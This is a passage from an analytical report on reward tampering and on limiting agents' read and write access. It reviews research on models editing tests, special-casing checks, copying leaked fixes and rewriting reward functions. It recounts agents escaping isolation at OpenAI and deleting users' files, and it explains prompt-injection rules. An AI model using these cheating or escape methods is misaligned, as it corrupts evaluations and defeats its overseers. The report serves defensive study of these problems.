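| Current-reward, ignores its own change | 10 | 9 | Allows |

The standard agent allows this correction because the new function gives it just as much reward as the old one. It would still tamper if it could make the new function give more reward.

In the diagram, the agent that anticipates its own change has a longer path:

action → future reward function → future action → state of the world → reward by today's standard

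An agent no longer has this path if it plans as if today's function will guide all its future actions. The last agent in the table plans this way, so it expects to close ten reports, even though it will actually close three and then fix seven bugs. It leaves the developer alone because of this mistaken forecast.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the same choices with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The scorer wrongly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the scorer. A standard agent sets the scorer to reward both and collects everything. A current-reward agent that anticipates that the correction would change its own behavior avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores this change lets the user correct the scorer and collects diamonds.

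The agent that ignores its own change has drawbacks too. It doesn't protect the reward function from accidents, and it can't prepare for an expected correction. For example, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them to make room for diamonds.

Other designs let the agent plan for corrections by treating the intended reward function as something to learn. An agent can infer it from what the user does and says, or work out what the function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Such an agent has no reason to push the user towards an easier goal. But it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative, and it might interrogate the user to learn the goal.

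These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption can fail when others can see the function. For example, an agent might rewrite its own reward function to convince a negotiating partner that it will cooperate.

A more practical objection is that ordinary training may not produce a current-reward agent at all. The formula assumes that the agent predicts the results of its plans and scores them with a function it can consult. A language model usually can't consult its reward function while it works, and training reinforces whatever received a high score, including tampering. Everitt and colleagues cited analyses suggesting that some common learning algorithms may naturally produce agents that protect their reward function, while others may produce agents that are indifferent to changes in it. They left the work of turning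 their designs into practical training methods and testing them to later research.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action and gets feedback on that same action, so if the action corrupts the feedback, training reinforces it. In their method, decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently at each step. It carries out one, asks a supervisor for feedback on the other, and learns only from that feedback.

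Suppose an agent fixes a bug half the time and edits the scorer the other half. The supervisor's honest approval is 1 for fixing a bug and 0 for editing the scorer, but each edit adds 10 points to whatever feedback arrives at that step.

| Training method | Average feedback on fixing a bug | Average feedback on editing the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

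With decoupled approval, the agent has tampered in half the cases where it asks about fixing a bug and in half the cases where it asks about editing the scorer. Both averages therefore rise by 5 and the true difference of 1 remains, so training favours fixing the bug.

The general argument is short. Write δ(s, q) for the honest approval of queried action q in state s, b for the bonus from tampering, and π(q|s) for the probability that the model picks q. The training software multiplies the feedback by ∇log π(q|s), the direction in which to adjust the model to make q more likely. The average adjustment is

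E[(δ(s, q) + b) ∇log π(q|s)] = E[δ(s, q) ∇log π(q|s)] + E[b] · E[∇log π(q|s)]

The last term splits into two factors because the model chooses the queried action independently of the action that produces the bonus. The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one, so they can't all rise together. This leaves the adjustment that honest feedback would have produced. The supervisor doesn't have to notice the tampering, or even know it is possible.

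Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard agents tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their task well. But one version of the algorithm collects feedback on some actions more often than others, and agents trained without a correction for this learned to tamper.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. This is generous, because an agent that can edit a scorer could add the 10 points only to feedback on editing the scorer. In the example, the average feedback would then be 1 for fixing a bug and 5 for editing the scorer, so training would favour tampering again. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption. They also noted that if tampering can corrupt the feedback in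 any way at all, no method can learn the right behaviour.

The supervisor must also judge an action's long-term consequences without seeing the agent carry it out. This makes the method awkward for coding agents, because developers usually score code by running it.

### Evidence from language models

The best-known early experiment on language models is reported in Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they trained models on a curriculum of tasks with more and more opportunity for gaming, then put the models in a new situation where they could rewrite their own reward function. Some did so, although nobody had trained them to.

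The tampering happened in less than 1% of trials. Denison and colleagues tried retraining the models not to game the tasks and training them to be harmless, but neither eliminated the tampering. The result shows that models that learn to game their tasks can go on to tamper with how they are scored. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice because, according to the review, ordinary training may never resemble the artificial curriculum. The review considered this study together with a 2025 study of gaming in reasoning models, and rated the evidence on reward hacking as a weak positive signal.

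*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a more direct demonstration. The researchers trained a model on coding problems and gave it write access to the code that evaluated its answers. The model learned to replace the checks in the test function with print statements, so any answer passed. This is reward tampering in the strict sense, but the researchers said they had given the model this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and that production systems don't typically allow it.

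Evidence from less artificial settings is harder to interpret because it often mixes tampering with other kinds of cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek (2026) reported that METR's estimate for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Cheating can greatly distort such an estimate, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the cheating involved changing the scorer.

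In 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several companies. In some, a model tried to shape an evaluation, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on its behalf. Anthropic chose these cases to make abstract risks concrete, so they are evidence that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

### OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026

The most serious known case comes from OpenAI's research systems. In July 2026, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks.

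OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI believes this reinforcement may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July.

Much of the cheating that OpenAI described involved reading rather than tampering. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in the testing interface, used the flaw to reach the original package, and copied it into its answer for a high reward. The agent broke the rules of the task but did not change how its answer was scored.

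From 9 July, other agents tried to change the evaluation by replacing a trusted program that ExploitGym uses as a target with one they controlled, which would have made their task easy. OpenAI found that they put the false version in a shared store from which the evaluation fetches programs, but found no evidence that anything ran it. This was an attempt to corrupt what the scorer measures, since an agent could have produced the right answer without finding the flaw it was supposed to find.

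On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's account of that day, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The agents therefore had both read and write access to parts of the process that judged them.

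Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined events from 26 June to 13 July, so their findings don't cover the changed settings. They concluded that the agents attacking Hugging Face seemed to care mainly about learning how the evaluation would score them, and less about stealing the answers.

According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the grader also checked whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw. These agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the answer alone wouldn't count. OpenAI's internal version of the grader didn't make that check, so the continued attacks didn't raise their scores. Keeping the real grading code secret wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents were acting on a mistaken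 belief about it.

The incident is strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes attack the systems around an evaluation, but it can't be used to estimate how often. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, trained the main model to be persistent, and set tasks that required hacking. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task and permission to give up would have had less reason to attack the grader.

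OpenAI has since tightened isolation and invested more in monitoring its models' written reasoning. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on what the company calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. Monitoring can catch an agent before it changes anything, but it will miss an agent that doesn't write down its plans. OpenAI also cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

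### What denying write access leaves open

The obvious precaution is to stop agents from writing to the scorer, and developers have no good reason to skip it. *From Rebound to Remedy* studied reducing reward hacking by intervening in the model's internal activity, but acknowledged that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler. In that experiment, read-only tests would have stopped the model from replacing the checks.

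A scorer has to read something the agent produced, which Biba's "no read down" rule forbids when the scorer is trusted and the agent is not. The developer can only control how the scorer breaks this rule. If the tests run in the same process as the agent's code, for example, that code may be able to alter the result without touching the test files. It is safer to run the submission separately and have the scorer check its output from outside, much as Clark and Wilson wanted a certified program to turn outside information into valid records. Running it separately still doesn't help if the scorer relies on a forged log.

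The scorer also relies on other software. In the attempted swap of 9 July, the agents targeted the store that supplied the evaluation's programs, so they did not need to edit the grading code. A developer who protects only the grader's own folder would miss this, just as a list of protected settings files leaves out the build script that a server runs at night. The protection has to cover everything the scorer loads, including the software packages it installs and the settings that select which tests it runs.

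Permissions also fail when an agent can defeat the system that enforces them. The agents of 19 July reached the evaluation settings by breaking through OpenAI's security. Everitt and colleagues accepted that isolating or encrypting the reward process can prevent tampering, but they doubted that this would keep working as agents become more capable, so they wanted agents with no reason to tamper. So far their designs have less practical support than ordinary access control, which at least works against agents that can't defeat it.

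This evidence only partly supports the claim that an agent's own controls are the least protected things it can write to. Developers don't usually give agents direct write access to the scorer. They have more trouble protecting what the scorer depends on, and they can't make some of it read-only.

An agent scored by human feedback can change its score by flattering a reviewer or hiding a bad result in a long report. It needs only permission to send messages, and taking away that permission would also stop it from reporting its work.

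An agent can also affect its own training through its actions if the developer trains the model on records of its attempts, because everything the agent does in them becomes training data. It can change the conditions under which other agents train as well. At OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another during training runs in May, and the model mainly responsible for the July incident trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. Other agents had therefore altered the environment in which some of the model's training took place, without having to edit a reward function.

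Everitt and colleagues mainly analysed agents that learn while they act, and left training on stored data for later work. That gap matters more when developers use models to grade or label training data for other models. A model that mislabels a transcript, as in one of Anthropic's case studies, could then influence what its successor learns. Making the training files read-only after labelling would not prevent this, because the model was authorised to assign the labels.

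## Experiments that restrict reading and writing separately

An agent that can't edit its scorer can still raise its score by reading something the developer meant to hide, such as the answers. Several research groups have measured both kinds of cheating, and a few have restricted one kind at a time.

### One lock on the evaluator, one on the data

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) made the clearest comparison in *RewardHackingAgents*. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each task was a folder containing a training script, an evaluation script that computed the score, and the data. Some of the data was held out, meaning the training script should never use it. The agent proposed edits to the files, and the researchers' software applied them, ran the scripts, logged which files the code opened, and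 compared the reported score with a trusted one.

An agent could cheat by editing the evaluation script (a write) or by having the training script use the held-out data (a read). Atinafu and Cohen built a lock against each and ran tests with neither lock, each lock alone, and both. The table gives the share of episodes in which each kind of cheating succeeded.

| Condition | Evaluator locked | Held-out data locked | Scripted attack on evaluator | Scripted attack on data | Unscripted agents, either route |
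|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | no | no | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator lock | yes | no | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Data lock | no | yes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Full lock | yes | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The evaluator lock computes the score from a clean copy of the script kept elsewhere, so the agent can still edit the script in its folder, but the edit doesn't affect the score. With the data lock, any attempt to open the held-out files during training fails with an error.

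The scripted attacker always tried both routes, so its results are all 0% or 100%. They mainly confirm that each lock works without also blocking the other route. An attacker willing to use either route cheated every time unless both locks were on.

The unscripted agents were language models prompted to improve the score, with no suggestion that they cheat. They tried to change the evaluator in half of the episodes, and the log recorded no reads of held-out data during training. Locking the evaluator therefore eliminated the observed cheating, while locking the data made no difference. The evaluator lock increased the median running time by about 25% to 31%, but even the full lock added only about 2% in control runs where the agent edited nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation and checking that active agents trigger.

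These results provide little evidence about today's coding agents. The two models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen1.5 model with 7 billion, both tiny by current standards. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as attempted tampering, though a weak model might rewrite a file without any plan to cheat. But the reported scores were often well above the true ones, so the edits can't all have been harmless.

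The rate of one half is also suspicious. Atinafu and Cohen ran two types of unscripted agent, "naive" and "instruction", each in half of the episodes. If one type always edited the evaluator and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly 50%. This remains possible because they reported only the combined rate. Each model had 240 unscripted episodes per condition. If every episode were an independent coin toss, exactly 120 would involve tampering only about 5% of the time, and this would happen with both models only about 0.3% of the time. Atinafu and Cohen may have rounded, since they also give the rate as "≈50%". But if one agent type does account for all the tampering, the result mostly reflects how that agent was programmed.

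The absence of logged reads is also weak evidence, because the log counted only files that code opened during training and could miss reads by other programs that the code started. A coding agent with a command line has much easier ways to look at a file.

### Tests that agents can edit, read or not see

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied agents that fix software and have to pass tests. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and 103 shorter programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. In another version, the tests required both 2 and 3 for the same input.

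The instructions told agents to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest agent should fail every altered task, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated much less on the shorter problems, where it passed 2.9% of those with one wrong value.

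By default, agents could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues tried two restrictions, making the tests read-only and hiding them. They also ran the original tasks to see how much each restriction hurt honest work.

| Access to the tests | Cheating on altered tasks | Success on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | 38% on average with contradictory tests | 83% on average |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for models that edit tests | Better than with hidden tests |
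| Hidden | Near zero | Worse than with visible tests |

The two averages cover all the models in the study, with repeated attempts allowed.

Read-only access works well only against some models because editing the tests is one of four ways to cheat. An agent can also:

- write a special case that recognises the test's input and returns whatever the test demands;
- count how often a test has called a function and return a different answer each time;
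- redefine what "equal" means in the program, so that a comparison succeeds whatever the values are.

The other three cheating methods involve writing only to the program that the agent has to fix, so a developer can't forbid that writing without making the job impossible. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited them in more than 79% of their cheating runs. Making the tests read-only removed this method, and Zhong and colleagues found the restriction particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time, so they still had three methods that they already used regularly.

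Hiding the tests works against all four methods, since an agent can't easily write a special case for a test it has never seen. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code written to handle a range of possible tests. Limiting reading therefore protected the score more than limiting writing did. But hiding the tests also deprives honest agents of useful information, because a real test often specifies a detail that the bug report left vague.

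These models all date from 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the impossible tasks, and each cheated on 78% to 100% of them. The paper describes hard-coding the contradictory tests as a reflex for capable coding models. If models now usually cheat by writing special cases for the tests, making the tests read-only will help less than it did in 2025.

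It's hard to say how much of the increase comes from the models, because small changes in wording have large effects. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions. Letting agents give up and ask for a human reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped Opus 4.1 much less.

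### Agents that look up the answer

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the fix is often on the public web. It may also be in the project's version history if whoever prepared the task forgot to remove the later changes.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 study from the coding company Cursor, Jain had a language model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the version history. Of the runs that succeeded, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

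Cursor then removed the version history and blocked the internet, except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. GPT models generally lost less than the newest Claude models, so newer models cheating more doesn't fully explain the differences.

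The drop is smaller than one might expect from the audit. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes involved copying, it copied the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't copy. It could apparently have fixed about three-quarters of the bugs whose fixes it copied by itself. The 14 points may also overstate the effect of cheating, because blocking the internet stops an agent from reading ordinary documentation too. Jain also noted that agents cheated more when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

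Cursor has a commercial reason to criticise public benchmarks, because it promotes its own, which is based on private code. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result unlikely to help it sell the model.

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs and found the same kinds of cheating, but far less often. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose answers are secret strings, it found that GPT-5 had solved a puzzle using a published solution three times, and o3 once. In two of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, o3 read a newer version of the code and used the fix.

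The same logs also contain attempts to cheat by writing. Five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, for example to change the expected result or skip a failing test. None of these edits worked, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. Cheating by reading worked because CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software.

Successful cases of cheating mostly show which route the evaluator left open, and are not evidence that agents prefer reading to writing. On SWE-bench Verified, more models tried to edit the tests than successfully looked up the fix.

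SWE-bench is also evidence against the claim that designers neglect write access. Its scoring already undid edits to the tests, but its designers overlooked that agents could read the future version history still present in some task environments.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends restricting both what agents can read and what they can write. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline and advises others to stop agents from editing scoring files, remove leaked answers and add tests that agents never see. For cybersecurity tasks, it still allows software installation and a list of approved websites, because a human expert would use them too. An evaluation that blocks every leak can underestimate what an agent could do in normal working conditions.

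### What agents do with a folder of answers

Roth and colleagues tested reading more directly in August 2026. They added a folder called "admin", containing the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software recorded whenever an agent opened these files. The table shows how often agents opened the files with no warning, with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and with an instruction not to read the folder.

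| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The first column doesn't really measure rule-breaking, because a note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't tell agents to leave them alone. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The general warning is more realistic, because a developer who knew which file had leaked would just delete it.

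Agents can also interpret an instruction narrowly. In one run with the explicit ban on reading the folder, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, reasoning that this might be allowed because the instruction only mentioned reading. Biba's definition of observing includes execution, so a ban on observing the folder would have covered running the scripts. Permissions that denied all access to the folder would have prevented it.

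These rates can't be compared with Atinafu and Cohen's finding that agents edited the evaluator in half of the episodes, because Roth and colleagues planted answers for agents to read but gave them no equally easy way to change the scorer.

### Several defences at once

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) came closer to comparing the two kinds of restriction on stronger models. It tested 13 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data or searching server logs. The standard setup left some of the grader's files next to the task, as real evaluations often do. In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. The model found a file containing the answers and used it to finish in two steps.

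Thaman tried four defences separately and then together.

| Defence | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks after each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grader | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The task success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% without the defences to 82.8% with all of them, which is encouraging for developers who might expect strict limits to interfere with legitimate tasks.

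Reduced file access and the protected grader had similar effects, but the experiment doesn't isolate restrictions on reading or on writing. Reduced file access, which seems to limit reading, also made the task folder read-only. The protected grader, which seems to limit writing, also included stricter checks on the format of the answers.

Some of the defences must also have prevented some of the same cheating, since their separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points and there were only 6.5 points of cheating to remove. Thaman did not report results for any pair of defences, so it is impossible to tell whether a read limit adds much once the grader is protected.

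Taking answers from files that weren't part of the task made up 24% of the cheating, and tampering made up 19%. The largest category, at 31%, was faking or skipping earlier steps. A run that involved both leaked answers and tampering was classified mainly as tampering, so these shares may understate how often agents read something they shouldn't have.

All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, even though the opportunities for cheating stayed the same. For o3, the rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found less cheating on harder tasks when no honest solution existed. These findings may both be right, because an easy task with no honest solution may just be one where the agent quickly understands the code well enough to cheat.

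### Cheating that gets past both locks

Agents can often get an undeserved score without opening a forbidden file or touching the scorer. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass tests without doing the task, and collected 3,632 successful runs on 331 tasks. In 2,243 of these runs (62%), the agent's submission passed the tests while doing no real work. The agent read the scorer's code or an answer key in 529 runs, replaced or altered programs on the computer in 428, and tampered with shared inputs in 322. The categories overlap, and an agent may have read the tests first to find out what it could fake. The prompt asked for cheating, so the figures show which methods work on these benchmarks, not how often agents would choose them.

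A permitted submission can also disable the check. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to prove a theorem in Lean. The agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off Lean's final check. The scorer ran separately and rebuilt the project from scratch, but it used the agent's setting and gave full marks, so the agent didn't need write access to the scorer.

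In another of their cases, an agent had to work out which telecoms records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and converted them into the required format. Another agent did the task honestly and also got full marks. The scores were based only on the finished answers, so they didn't distinguish the two agents.

Zheng and colleagues also worked out what six common isolation methods would have prevented. Running the scorer in its own environment would have removed most of the weaknesses in four of their seven categories. None of the six methods would have helped when an evaluation handled errors in the agent's favour, or when the tests failed to capture the task's actual goal.

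The shortcut can even be in data that the agent has to read. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three prediction tasks with a read-only evaluator. In one task, each row of data came from a particular source, such as a user or device, and the value to predict was

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β·x is the part an agent can learn to predict from them, and b is a fixed amount that differs from source to source. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could estimate b by averaging earlier values from the same source. This lowered its error on the public test but was useless on a hidden test with new sources.

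Language-model judges classified 82.5% of runs on this task as reward hacking, and 57.1% across all three tasks. That label is debatable, because averaging by source is a sensible method if the same sources will appear again, and the sample log in the agents' instructions listed a group average as something to try. Runs where the prompt warned against such shortcuts provide better evidence. The overall rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. File permissions could not have helped, because the agent needed the training data to do the task.

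### Are the two locks independent?

The read and write restrictions work independently, since each closes one route and leaves the other open. But the protection each gives depends on the other, because an attacker who will take whichever route is open can get around either restriction alone. A developer who doesn't know which route an agent will take needs both.

It's less clear whether closing one route makes agents switch to the other. If agents try to read the answers more often when they can't edit the scorer than when they can, they are switching, and locking the scorer loses some of its benefit. Atinafu and Cohen's unscripted agents never tried to read the answers in either case, but such weak models might not have thought of it anyway. The other experiments either left out one of the routes or changed several things at once.

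Whether agents cheat by reading or by writing seems to depend heavily on which is easier. Agents asked to fix a famous bug look up the fix if they have internet access, and agents that can edit the test often do so when the task has no honest solution. A fair comparison would therefore make the two routes about equally easy to find and use, then open and close each one separately. It would use current models and include tasks they can solve honestly and tasks they can't. It would also need to vary the prompt, since a sentence or two can change the cheating rate more than a permission does.

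Such a test should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and report each model and agent program separately. The operating system should do the logging, so that an agent can't avoid being logged by starting another program. Hidden tests would catch special cases that neither lock prevents. Reliably detecting a rise in R from 20% to 30% would take roughly 300 runs per condition, slightly more than the 240 that Atinafu and Cohen ran.

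## Which does more harm, and what can be undone

Few developers can secure everything at once, so they have to decide which mistakes would do the most harm. That depends largely on whether anyone can undo the mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

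A saved copy of a private file can meet all three conditions. A leak can't, because an outsider has the data.

### The case for restricting reading first

Deleting a leaked message doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. A leaked password can do less lasting damage than a leaked medical history, which can't be cancelled. A company can cancel the password within minutes, although a thief may already have used it to copy or change something.

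The best-known rule for preventing leaks comes from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker can plant an instruction in untrusted content, and the agent may then fetch private data and send it out. Removing the untrusted content, the access to private data or the route out stops the attack. Willison considers the route out the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts that route by limiting outgoing requests. Willison distrusts filters that try to recognise malicious text, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

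None of the trifecta's three conditions is about damage to data. External communication counts as a write here, but it matters to the trifecta only as a way for secrets to get out. In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails an assistant instructions to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant with no way to communicate externally could still delete the messages.

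In late 2025, Meta built a broader rule on this idea. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C includes writing, but it doesn't distinguish between deleting a database and sending an email. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent whose job needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

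Meta designed the rule to limit prompt injection, but an agent can do harm without any hostile input. One with B and C, for example, can misread an honest request and wipe a production database. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is easy to read as covering such mistakes too.

The rule also applies to one session at a time, which leaves a gap for agents with memory. One commentator, in a post also called *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), guessed that "change state" doesn't include the agent's own internal state. If that's right, a poisoned memory could carry an attack from one session into the next even though both sessions followed the rule.

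The exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts is good evidence for putting reading and disclosure first. The employee had pasted in the instructions, so there was no departure from the user's wishes for the model's defences to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, and concluded that only limits in the environment would have stopped the attack. The attack could also spread by accident. When staff discussed the working prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack.

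Credentials are a special case because whoever steals them may also get the right to change or delete things. Limiting what an agent can read can therefore prevent someone else from making harmful changes.

Waghmare and Sufi have some evidence that a rule about writing alone would miss leaks. They took 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worked out when various rules would have required a person's approval. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required approval before 18 of these actions. A second rule, which also treated fetching a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, would have required approval before all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the first. Nobody reran the agents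 with either rule in place, so these results don't show how many harmful actions the rules would have prevented.

### The case for restricting writing first

Most of the harm users report comes from write access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting accounted for 44% of the 207, deletion for 39% and leaks for 17%. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were beyond full recovery and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

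Prompt injection contributed to the incident in only 21 of the 290 reports, while the model's own wrong actions contributed in 130. The trifecta and the Rule of Two were not designed for most of these cases.

Public reports are a biased sample, though. Developers will probably post about a deleted home directory, but they may never find out that their agent sent a key to a stranger. In 8% of the cases where user awareness was known, the affected user never noticed, and these were typically credential leaks that security researchers reported. The study therefore can't show whether bad writes are more common than leaks.

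In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. This would be one of the largest recent losses, but the original post is gone and nobody has independently confirmed the scale.

The fullest account, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), is in Russian. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged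 to the mirror.

The agent told the developer that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script had also damaged the folder holding the project's Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

This was possible because the agent could run a newly written script with the developer's own file rights. A rule allowing deletion only inside the mirror would have helped if the system had checked where each path really led. Anthropic warns that in Cowork, too, a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux system.

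Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an even simpler mistake. Claude ran a cleanup command that named three project folders and, at the end, the user's home directory. The user lost documents, family photos and the computer's password store, which Claude Code needed to log in. Claude again had access to a command line with all the user's rights. Limiting writes to the project folder would have saved the photos. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a commercial interest in such stories.

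*Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, March 2026) relays a report of an agent that deleted 2.5 years of records. The agent's permission to delete snapshots mattered most, because the developers could otherwise have restored the database from them.

Bad writes can also go unnoticed. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, a developer recounts seeing a strange number in the code editor and finding that an earlier commit had made Git stop tracking 876 files, leaving only seven tracked. The files were still on the disk and the commit history was intact, so this was only a nuisance. A wrong number in a spreadsheet might not have produced any visible sign.

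A faulty write can also harm people who never used the agent, such as customers who install software released through a script the agent damaged.

### One database, three kinds of access

Suppose a company lets an agent answer questions about 50,000 customers. The table compares the worst outcomes under three kinds of access. "Versioned" means the database keeps every earlier version of each record and the agent can't delete those versions.

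| Access | Worst leak | Worst change | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | All 50,000 records | None | Nothing can recall the records; the company can warn customers and replace passwords |
| Read and write, versioned | All 50,000 records | False records that people use until someone notices | Find the bad changes, restore the old values, keep later good changes and repair the consequences |
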